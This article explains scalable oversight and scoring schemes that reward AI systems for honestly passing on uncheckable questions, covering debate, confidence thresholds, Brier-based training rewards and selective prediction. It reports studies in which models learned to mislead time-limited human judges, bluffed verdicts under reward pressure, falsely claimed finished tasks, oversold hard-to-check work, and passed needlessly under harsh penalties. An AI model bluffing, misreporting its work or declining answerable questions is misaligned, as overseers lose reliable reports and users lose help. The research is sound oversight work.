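# Incentives for AI systems to report honestly that a question exceeds the oversight budget

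## What it means for a question to exceed the oversight budget

People who train or use an AI system have limited time, money and computation for deciding which of its answers to accept. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight, the research field that deals with this limit, as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the difficulty as keeping oversight reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. Some questions exceed this budget, meaning that nobody can check any answer to them within it. An honest system would report that, but a system rewarded whenever an overseer accepts its answer has a reason to give a confident answer instead.

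The overseer is the person, institution or weaker model that checks and rewards answers, and the oversight budget is how much checking the overseer can do for one question. Researchers measure this budget in different units. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave human judges three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) counts how often a procedure has to consult human judgement. A system passes on a question when it declines to answer, whatever reason it gives. An over-budget report is a pass that gives as its reason that the overseer could not check any answer within the budget.

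### A large code change and one hour

Suppose a company asks a model whether a 40,000-line change to its payment software is free of security flaws, and one engineer has an hour to review the answer. If the model reports a flaw and supplies an input that makes the program leak a card number, she can check the claim within a minute by running the input. If the model reports that the change is clean, she has nothing to run. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) base their experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* on the fact that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

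An hour of checking gives the engineer little reassurance. Experts have studied OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, for years. Yet according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), an AI system from the company AISLE discovered all twelve of the previously unknown vulnerabilities that the OpenSSL maintainers patched in January 2026. Standard tools may not help the engineer much either. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL, a common security scanner, flagged none of the 90 AI-written programs it was run on, though a formal solver had proved that they were flawed. The models that had written the programs did much better when asked to review their own work, identifying 70 of 89 as vulnerable, but they still missed about one in five.

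### Five reasons for "I don't know"

Now suppose the model passes. The engineer reads "I don't know", and at least five different situations could lie behind it.

The model may lack the answer. For example, the change may call an obscure cryptographic routine, and the model may not have learned enough in training to tell whether the call is safe. A better-informed model would not need to pass on the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models that lack the answer to students who guess on a hard exam question because a guess might earn marks and a blank will not.

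A question may also be ill-posed. For example, asking whether a change is free of flaws does not specify who might attack it, and a change can be safe on a company's internal network but unsafe on the open internet. The useful response is then to ask for the missing facts or to answer separately for each reading, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts both as proper ways to abstain. Models seldom do this. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the under-specified questions. The paper also found that a model may recognise that information is missing and still give a definite answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models attempted 471 answers to under-specified prompts, and only 27 of those began by stating an assumption or noting the gap.

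A third possibility is that no general method exists for answering questions of that kind. For example, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever misbehave in a given way. A model could correctly cite this theorem as its reason for declining to assess the code change, but the theorem would be mostly irrelevant, because it only rules out a method that works for all programs, and many particular programs are easy to check.

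The model's own computation may also have run out. It read 25,000 of the 40,000 lines and then reached the limit on how much text it can work with at once. Here an honest pass would state where the reading stopped. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the opposite habit in Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On large tasks the model often stopped as it neared that limit and claimed to have finished. When a user asked directly whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. (This is one researcher's working experience, not a measured sample.)

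Finally, the model may have an answer that it cannot show to this overseer within the budget. It has read every line and has good reason to think the change is clean, but its evidence is thousands of small facts about how the functions interact, and the engineer can verify perhaps fifty of them in her hour. Buhl and colleagues raise the general problem that a system may have learned something as a heuristic, from many examples, and that turning this knowledge into a step-by-step argument might take a very large tree of claims. People can have a similar problem. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debates between people about physics puzzles, including a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed what the slinky does, but the debaters could not easily find a compelling explanation of why, and the team decided to avoid questions like that.

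An over-budget report describes this last situation. Missing knowledge and exhausted computation are facts about the model, and a missing detail or a missing general method is a fact about the question. Whether an answer can be checked in an hour depends on both the answer and the overseer. The same report about the same code might become false if the engineer had a team and a month, or a formal specification and a program that checks proofs. The situations can overlap. A model with no answer may still see correctly that any answer would take more than an hour to verify, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) groups ignorance and lack of time as two reasons a question can be too hard.

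The difference matters a great deal for rewarding honesty, because an overseer can usually find some evidence for the other kinds of pass. She can test the model on questions with known answers to see how much it knows. A gap in a question is generally visible once someone points to it, a theorem comes with a proof, and a log shows how much computation the model used. An over-budget report is a claim that no argument short enough to fit into the hour would give her good grounds for a verdict. She could refute that claim by finding an argument that does, but failing to find one proves very little. Her search could fail whether the code is clean but nobody can show it briefly, the code has a flaw that the model could have pointed out, or the model never opened the files.

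So if she rewards the report without checking it, an idle model gets as much reward as a diligent one. But if she gives no reward for it, the model does better to call the code clean and risk being wrong.

### How training turns a verdict into behaviour

In a comparison with human experts, Barnes and colleagues argue that paying a physicist by how good the answers look to a layperson will encourage lazy and incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of incentive to a model many thousands of times. In the common version that Bottman and Oblomkov study, the model writes several answers to one question, a reward rule scores each, and the training step compares each score with the group's average. The step then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, so whether an answer is true affects training only through its score.

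Suppose an overseer can only accept or reject, and an accepted answer earns one point while anything else earns none. This works on questions she can check, because she accepts only correct answers. She cannot check the code change, so suppose she accepts 60% of confident "clean" verdicts, whether or not the code is clean. In a group of eight answers, five are confident and three are passes. She accepts three of the five, so the group averages 3/8, or 0.375. The confident answers average 0.6, above the group average, and the passes score zero, below it. The training step therefore makes confidence more likely and passing less likely, and so will the next one. Lowering her acceptance rate to 5% slows this but does not reverse it, because a confident answer still has some chance of earning a point and a pass has none. If she rejects everything she cannot check, a bluff (a confident answer given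 without good grounds because it may be accepted) and an honest pass both earn nothing, so training does not favour honesty.

The model can also get stuck once it stops producing passes, because the groups then contain none for a reward to reinforce.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar effect in two small code models. The models judged Python functions, half of which had a planted bug. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward with no check, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function really failed. Calling a buggy function "correct" was therefore a bluff that always earned its reward, while an honest attempt earned one only when the counterexample worked, which at the start was a little over 70% of the time. When the researchers set the rewards so that an honest attempt was worth 95% of a bluff on average, each model ended up calling at most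 3% of the buggy functions buggy. Training can change what a model reports in this way without removing its ability to tell the cases apart. On a companion task in formal logic, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations before training, and it still separated true cases from false ones almost perfectly in the models whose honest reporting had collapsed.

The effect is less clear with human judges but goes in the same direction. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic proxy for that judgment used in training because asking a person every time would cost too much. For programs, the proxy was whether the code passed the two simplest available tests. After training, human approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.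 On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The judges spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before, so the increase was not due to less effort. The programs had become harder to read and better at passing the sort of test a person writes in ten minutes. When the model was trained on actual correctness instead, its errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

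These were small models by present standards, and the experiment gave them no reward for declining to answer. It also gave the judges little incentive to say they were unsure. A judge of programs earned $2 for declaring herself unsure. If she guessed at 75% confidence, she earned $4 when right and still $2 when wrong, so guessing never paid less. The researchers chose these payments to discourage unsure verdicts. But an overseer who has no incentive to say "I cannot tell" in her own verdicts is poorly placed to reward a model for saying it.

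A Redwood Research author sees newer models overselling their work, mostly on tasks that are hard to check, and expects that the same cause explains this, but has not demonstrated it.

### Calibration, checkers, judges and debate

Proposals for rewarding honest passes share a few ideas, including calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Everyday wording is a poor substitute for stated confidence, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* carried no hedge.

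A checker is a program or procedure that can confirm some answers, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A judge is a person or weaker model that decides by weighing what it sees. The two can disagree about the same work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared a coding benchmark's automated grader with the standards of the software's maintainers, and found that the maintainers would not have merged many of the changes that passed the grader.

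A judge who hears from only one model has to trust it to some degree, so debate adds a second. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, two systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner in what is a zero-sum game. In the code review, one debater calls the change clean. The other points to a function that trusts a length supplied by the user. The first replies that the calling function checks the length beforehand, and the second shows a route that bypasses the caller. The engineer now has to read ten lines instead of 40,000. Debate saves effort because it follows a single disputed line of argument instead of the whole tree of possible arguments. It depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

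In an early test of debate, the oversight budget was six pixels. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from those pixels alone. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, with the liar committed in advance to one false label. Later experiments used text and human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in several of them, judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate when the experimenters assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

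Some questions may have no short way to verify the answer. If a 40,000-line code change is clean, for example, there may be no ten lines that show it. A debater can exploit this by making a flawed argument that is too large for either side to find the error.

### The bluff and the needless pass

The model can err by bluffing or by making a needless pass, which means declining a question that it could have answered and the overseer could have checked. Measures against one error tend to produce the other. In another of their experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model that got about 70% of grade-school mathematics problems right when it answered. They gave no reward for "I don't know" and penalized a wrong answer roughly nine times as much as they rewarded a right one. The model ended up answering almost nothing. Their code models failed in a different way when the reward for catching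 bugs was too large. The share of sound programs they called correct fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52% afterwards.

Irving and colleagues saw the same tension in debate. They wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater could successfully argue that the ignorance was justified, because debate would be useless if debaters could plead ignorance on any question. Buhl and colleagues face a similar problem with a newer protocol that returns no answer to some queries. Withholding an answer keeps the protocol safe on those queries, but the protocol is not much use if they make up a large share of the relevant ones.

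The two errors also differ in how easily an overseer notices them. If the model passes on every code review, the company will know within a week, even if it cannot tell which passes were needless. Irving and colleagues point out that cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance and did not may never come to light. If the engineer accepts a bluff about flawed code, the review stays on record as successful until somebody exploits the flaw. If the code happened to be clean, nobody may ever learn that the model had no grounds for its answer.

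## Scoring that makes an honest pass worth more than a guess

To reward an honest pass on the code change, the engineer needs a score under which a model can do better by passing than by guessing. Suppose for now that she always learns, a month later, whether the code was clean. Even then, the most common way of scoring AI systems never gives a model a reason to pass.

### One point for a right answer and nothing otherwise

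Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that its best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, answering has an expected score of p and passing scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than passing unless p is 0, in which case the two are equal.

Kalai and colleagues consider a grader that gives each response one point or zero, accepts at least one response, and never gives the point to a pass. They prove that a test-taker who does not know which responses the grader accepts always has some answer with a higher expected score than a pass, whatever the test-taker believes. Access to a search engine does not change the result, because guessing still has a higher expected score than passing when the search finds nothing.

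Guessing can gain very little per question. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing for 10,000 strangers would earn about 27 points more than admitting ignorance every time. Asking a model not to guess may not help. In May 2025, Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

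In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini ahead by two points, although it made 49 more errors per hundred questions. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order.

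Some of this guessing starts before anyone scores an answer. A language model first learns to predict text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They say these errors are avoidable, because a model can pass. For example, a program that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and passed on everything else, would never invent a birthday.

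### The confidence threshold

The obvious repair is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a pass 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is a penalty that the overseer chooses. Answering is now worth

p − λ(1 − p)

points on average. This is above zero when p + λp is greater than λ, or in other words when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. A model that wants the highest expected score answers above it and passes below it.

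| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 or 3 and pass when it is 9. The table also helps to explain why the mathematics model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained came to pass on almost every question. With a penalty of roughly 9, it had to be right 90% of the time to come out ahead, and it fell well short of that. Its best policy was to pass on everything unless it could pick out the answers it was most sure of.

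A yes-or-no question needs a penalty λ above 1. The more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with λ = 1 a model asked only whether the code is clean or flawed would never gain by passing.

The threshold depends only on the gaps between the three rewards. As long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one, the threshold is (pass − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong). An overseer who dislikes negative marks can give 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for a pass and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 75%, the same as with λ = 3. Wen and colleagues' human judges earned as much for a wrong verdict at 75% confidence as for declaring themselves unsure, so their threshold was zero.

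The decision rule comes from Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to a pass, so the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. With the λ penalty for errors, a right answer scores 1 point more than a pass and 1 + λ points more than an error. The loss from a pass is therefore 1/(1 + λ) of the loss from an error, which makes the threshold 1 − c equal to λ/(1 + λ).

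*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. That precision is often unnecessary. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with c = 0.2, a system that knows its probability is above 0.8 does not need to know whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. The objection matters more when the model is on the wrong side of the threshold without knowing it. A model that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time will answer at a penalty of 9 and lose two points per question on average.

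### What benchmarks pay for a pass

Developers compare their models on public benchmarks, so benchmark scoring affects what they train for. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for a pass. These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, where a model repairs software and tests check whether the repair worked. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented facts. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, which will sometimes mark a wrong bluff as right.

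Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few more special tests for invented facts will achieve little while the main leaderboards reward guessing, so they propose changing the main benchmarks. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for λ. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 90% gives 9. A threshold of zero gives no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

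Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and exam instructions normally state the marking scheme. Benchmarks that penalize errors have mostly left the penalty out of the prompt. This makes comparisons between models partly arbitrary, because larger penalties favor models that pass more readily, and the models can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in the prompt. If the prompt states the confidence threshold for answering, one model can score best at every threshold by adjusting when it passes.

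Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

Ideally, a benchmark's threshold would set a penalty that matches the harm a wrong answer does in use, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Kalai and colleagues think an arbitrary or even random threshold would do, provided the instructions state it. This seems reasonable for comparing models, but it is less satisfactory for the engineer, who would lose far more from a missed leak of card numbers than from a missed typing error in a log message. A single λ gives both mistakes the same penalty, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is. They argue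 for the proposal but do not test it on a model.

### Scoring a stated confidence

The overseer learns from a pass only that the model's confidence was below the threshold. She may prefer to get the answer along with q, the model's stated probability that the answer is right, and decide for herself whether q is high enough. She then needs a score that gives the model an incentive to state q honestly.

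Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. (Some authors count low scores as good. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent literature does so. Here a higher score is better.)

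The best-known example comes from weather forecasting. Ziegel's lecture slides *Proper scoring rules* credit Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters of yes-or-no events cannot game a quadratic score. Write the outcome as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between q and the outcome, with a minus sign here so that higher is better. A model whose true probability of being right is p can expect

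−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. The other term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so an honest report has a higher expected score than any other.

The square is essential because a penalty equal to the plain gap between q and the outcome would reward exaggeration. Under that penalty, a model that is 70% sure would lose 0.42 on average if it reported 70%, but only 0.30 if it reported 100%. Under the Brier score, the honest report loses 0.21 on average and the exaggerated one loses 0.30.

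### A training reward built on the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a language model. It could not serve as the whole reward, because a language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. It could name Toledo as the capital of France, state a confidence of zero and collect a perfect Brier score. The researchers therefore added a point for being right:

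reward = outcome − (q − outcome)².

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For any given answer, the best stated confidence q is still p, the probability that the answer is right, because the point added for a correct answer does not depend on q. With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the same reward favors both honest confidence and the answer most likely to be right.

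An answer stated with full confidence earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. On average, a model that is only 30% sure would lose 0.4 by claiming certainty but earn 0.09 by honestly reporting 30%. An answer stated with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, the same as a pass under the penalty scheme. Since an honest report never earns less than 0 on average, the model has no reason to withhold an answer, and the threshold is set by the overseer rather than by the training reward.

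Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score, another common choice, gives a penalty of −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong, and this penalty can grow without limit. If the researchers had subtracted this penalty instead (with natural logarithms), the expected reward for an honest model that was 50% sure would have been about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would have received 0. The deliberate error would have been the better choice until the model was about 65% sure of its real answer. Damani and colleagues prove that their result also holds for other proper rules if the penalty is bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough.

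The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One training set had 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model learned to write out its reasoning, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with that answer and then state its confidence. They trained a comparison model on the same data with the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

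The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after sorting the answers into ten confidence bands.

| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, RLCR | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
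| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 52.5% | 50.9% |

The ordinary model's calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it always claimed certainty. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the ordinary model had not been trained to state its confidence and the researchers elicited it by adding a sentence at the end. They also tested a stronger alternative, a second model of the same size trained only to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, so it nearly matched or equalled RLCR on familiar questions, but it required running two models. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions.

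The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. When the researchers stopped the RLCR model from discussing its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An overseer should still be careful with these numbers. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's stated confidence was off by more than 20 percentage points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help her decide which answers to reject, since a model that is right 62% of the time could achieve perfect calibration by stating 62% on every question. On HotpotQA, RLCR's confidence was useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but well short of reliable. A right answer got higher confidence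 than a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### Double or nothing

All these scores apply to each question separately. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, studied how to pay crowd workers for a whole batch of questions. These workers label images or transcribe recordings online for a few cents a task. Requesters commonly pay by the amount of work completed, so workers guess when they are unsure. Shah and Zhou wanted a worker to skip every question on which her confidence is below a chosen threshold T and answer the rest.

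The requester mixes some questions with known answers into the batch at random, and the worker cannot tell which they are. Only these known-answer questions affect her pay. Each gets a factor of 1/T if she answers correctly, 1 if she skips it and 0 if she answers wrongly. With G such questions, the formula is

payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (product of the G factors).

Shah and Zhou's example has three known-answer questions, with T set to one half, a maximum payment of 80 cents and a minimum of zero. The worker starts with 10 cents. Each right answer doubles the sum, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Three right answers earn 80 cents, two right answers and a skip earn 40, and one right answer and two skips earn 20.

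Suppose she has 20 cents and one question left. If she skips it, she keeps the 20 cents. If she answers, she ends up with 40 cents with probability p and nothing otherwise, so answering earns more on average when p is above one half, the same threshold as with λ = 1.

Why such a harsh rule? Shah and Zhou start from a mild condition, which they call no free lunch: a worker whose every attempted answer is wrong should get only the minimum. They prove that theirs is the only payment rule that meets this condition and also gives workers the right incentive to skip. Take the minimum to be zero. If a worker's confidence is exactly T, the rule has to leave her indifferent between answering and skipping, so

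T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if she skips,

whatever happened on the other questions. Now consider a worker who answered one question wrongly and skipped the others. By the no-free-lunch condition she earns nothing. If she attempts one of the skipped questions instead, the equation requires her two possible payments to average out at zero. Neither payment can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating the step for each remaining skip shows that one error wipes out the pay, however many other answers are right. Once the pay for a wrong answer is zero, the equation also makes the pay for a right answer exactly 1/T times the pay for a skip.

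A gentler rule that adds up separate payments would also encourage honest skipping, but it pays more to people who contribute nothing. For the same three questions, it would pay about 27 cents for each right answer and 13 for each skip. Someone who picked at random between two options would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing. But double or nothing exposes honest workers to a lot of risk. A worker who answers ten known-answer questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only about a 35% chance of earning more than the minimum.

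Shah and Zhou also asked whether the requester could pay only the minimum to someone who got nothing right, including someone who skipped everything. No payment rule can do this and still persuade a worker who is unsure of every question to skip them all. Skipping would earn her only the minimum, while guessing could not earn less and might earn more. One-or-nothing scoring has the same fault on a single question. An honest pass therefore has to earn more than the minimum, and a lazy worker who skips without reading will collect the same amount. The requester can at least keep that amount small, at 10 cents with three known-answer questions and less than a tenth of a cent with ten.

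Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on nine tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, with 35 workers for each task and payment method. Workers who could skip questions and were paid under the double-or-nothing rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who could not skip and earned a fixed amount per right answer. Total pay was similar or lower in most tasks. In five multiple-choice tasks, they also took majority votes among several workers, and the new scheme often cut the remaining errors by half or more. They call these results preliminary, because people who meet a payment rule once, for small sums, may not work out its incentives. The experiment changed the skip option and the payment together, so it cannot show how much the payment contributed.

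### Someone has to learn the truth

Each of these rules bases its score on whether the answer was right, so someone has to check. Shah and Zhou describe proper scoring rules as a theory for cases where the person setting the payment can verify the information later. A weather forecaster's employer can wait a day to see what the weather was, and a crowdsourcing requester can use questions whose answers she already knows. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because a program can mark those almost perfectly and marking errors can make training unstable.

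Even if the truth were known, a pass under these rules would not mean that the question is over budget. The threshold for answering depends on how likely the answer is to be right, not on how hard it is to check. A model that is 97% sure the code change is clean does best to answer, even when the penalty is 9 and the engineer could not confirm the answer in the hour she has.

If nobody ever learns whether the code was clean, the engineer can score the model only on whether she accepted its verdict. The model's expected score then depends on her 60% acceptance rate for "clean" verdicts instead of on p. With a penalty of 1, the model does better to call every change clean than to pass, and with a penalty of 3, it does better to pass on every change, even those it knows are clean.

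## Selective prediction: choosing which questions to answer and which to send on

An overseer who can check only a few answers can let the model answer questions where it is reliable and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. Researchers call this selective prediction. A selective predictor combines a model that answers questions with a rule for when to pass, usually when a confidence score falls below a cut-off.

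*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses two measures for a system that can decline questions: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those questions. The overseer chooses an acceptable error rate and looks for the highest coverage that stays within it. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer this to setting a penalty for errors, because in many applications nobody can say what the penalty should be. Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

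### A curve from ten questions

Suppose a model has answered ten questions about small code changes, and the engineer has since learned which answers were right. The table sorts the questions by the model's confidence in its answers. Each row shows the result if she put the cut-off there, so that the model answered only that question and the ones above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
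|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here it stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the confident error, falls to 14%, and ends at 30%, the error rate when the model answers everything. With thousands of questions, the curve would be smoother. If the model had ranked its three errors last, the curve would have stayed at zero up to 70% coverage. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would on average be flat at 30%.

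Only the order of the confidences affects the curve, so halving every number in the first column would leave it unchanged. A poorly calibrated model can therefore be a good selective predictor. But the choice of confidence score matters a lot. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two common scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

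### A guarantee from held-out questions

The engineer cannot draw this curve for new questions, because she does not know which answers are right. She can draw it for held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. If she then picks the lowest cut-off at which the observed error rate meets her target, the error rate on new questions may still exceed it, because the observed rate is partly luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried this method with GPT-4 as a judge of summaries, aiming for it to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it judged. It met that target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

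It is safer to work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Suppose the model answers n held-out questions above some cut-off and gets E of them wrong. Let b be the error rate at which E or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ. If the true rate were higher than b, a result this good would be even less likely. The engineer can therefore treat b as an upper limit, with a probability of at most δ that the true rate is higher. When there are no errors, b solves

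(1 − b)^n = δ.

With δ = 0.05, the three right answers at the top of the table give b = 63%, so they show almost nothing. She would need 59 right answers in a row to bring b down to 5%, or 29 to bring it down to 10%.

She will also want to try several cut-offs, and each one she tries is another chance for the held-out questions to make the risk look lower than it is. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 held-out questions, and they use δ/13 in place of δ at each step. The chance that any of the 13 limits is too low is then at most δ. If the final limit is no higher than the target r, the method guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that selective risk is at most r.

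They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with about 5,000 held-out images and δ = 0.001. The network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it had to classify all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

The probability 1 − δ refers to the random draw of the held-out sample, and the error rate is an average over all answered questions. Neither describes any single answer, and the model can do badly on one group of questions even when the average is good. Guaranteeing the error rate separately for each group takes more answered examples. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many an overseer needs for an 80% chance of obtaining a guarantee of at most 10% error, with δ = 0.05. If the true error rate is 5%, a single guarantee takes 179 examples, and guarantees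 for fifty groups at once take 450 per group. If the true error rate is 9%, the guarantees for fifty groups take 13,407 per group.

### When the questions change in kind

The guarantee assumes that the held-out questions and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. Suppose the engineer chose her cut-off using changes to web pages, and the company then starts sending cryptographic code. A confidence of 0.9 might correspond to 97% accuracy on the web pages but 70% on the cryptographic code, and she couldn't see the difference from the scores alone. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that standard question-answering models are overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that interpret satellite images, passing on the least confident 10% improved accuracy on clean images. As the researchers degraded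 the images, the gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, passing on the least confident 10% reduced accuracy.

Priye and colleagues measured how correcting the cut-offs affected accuracy and coverage in a system that sorts users' requests by intent. When 30% of requests fell outside the categories the system knew, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75.3% under the old cut-offs. Correcting for the exact new mix raised accuracy to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%. Changes in the correct answers for the same inputs were harder to handle, because the inputs gave no sign of them. The researchers detected a small change of this kind within 2,000 monitoring checks only 11.3% of the time.

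An outdated cut-off can also make a model pass when it doesn't need to. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied cut-offs chosen on one multiple-choice benchmark to another. Two models then answered no questions, and a third answered 28.8%, compared with 69.5% under a cut-off chosen on the new benchmark.

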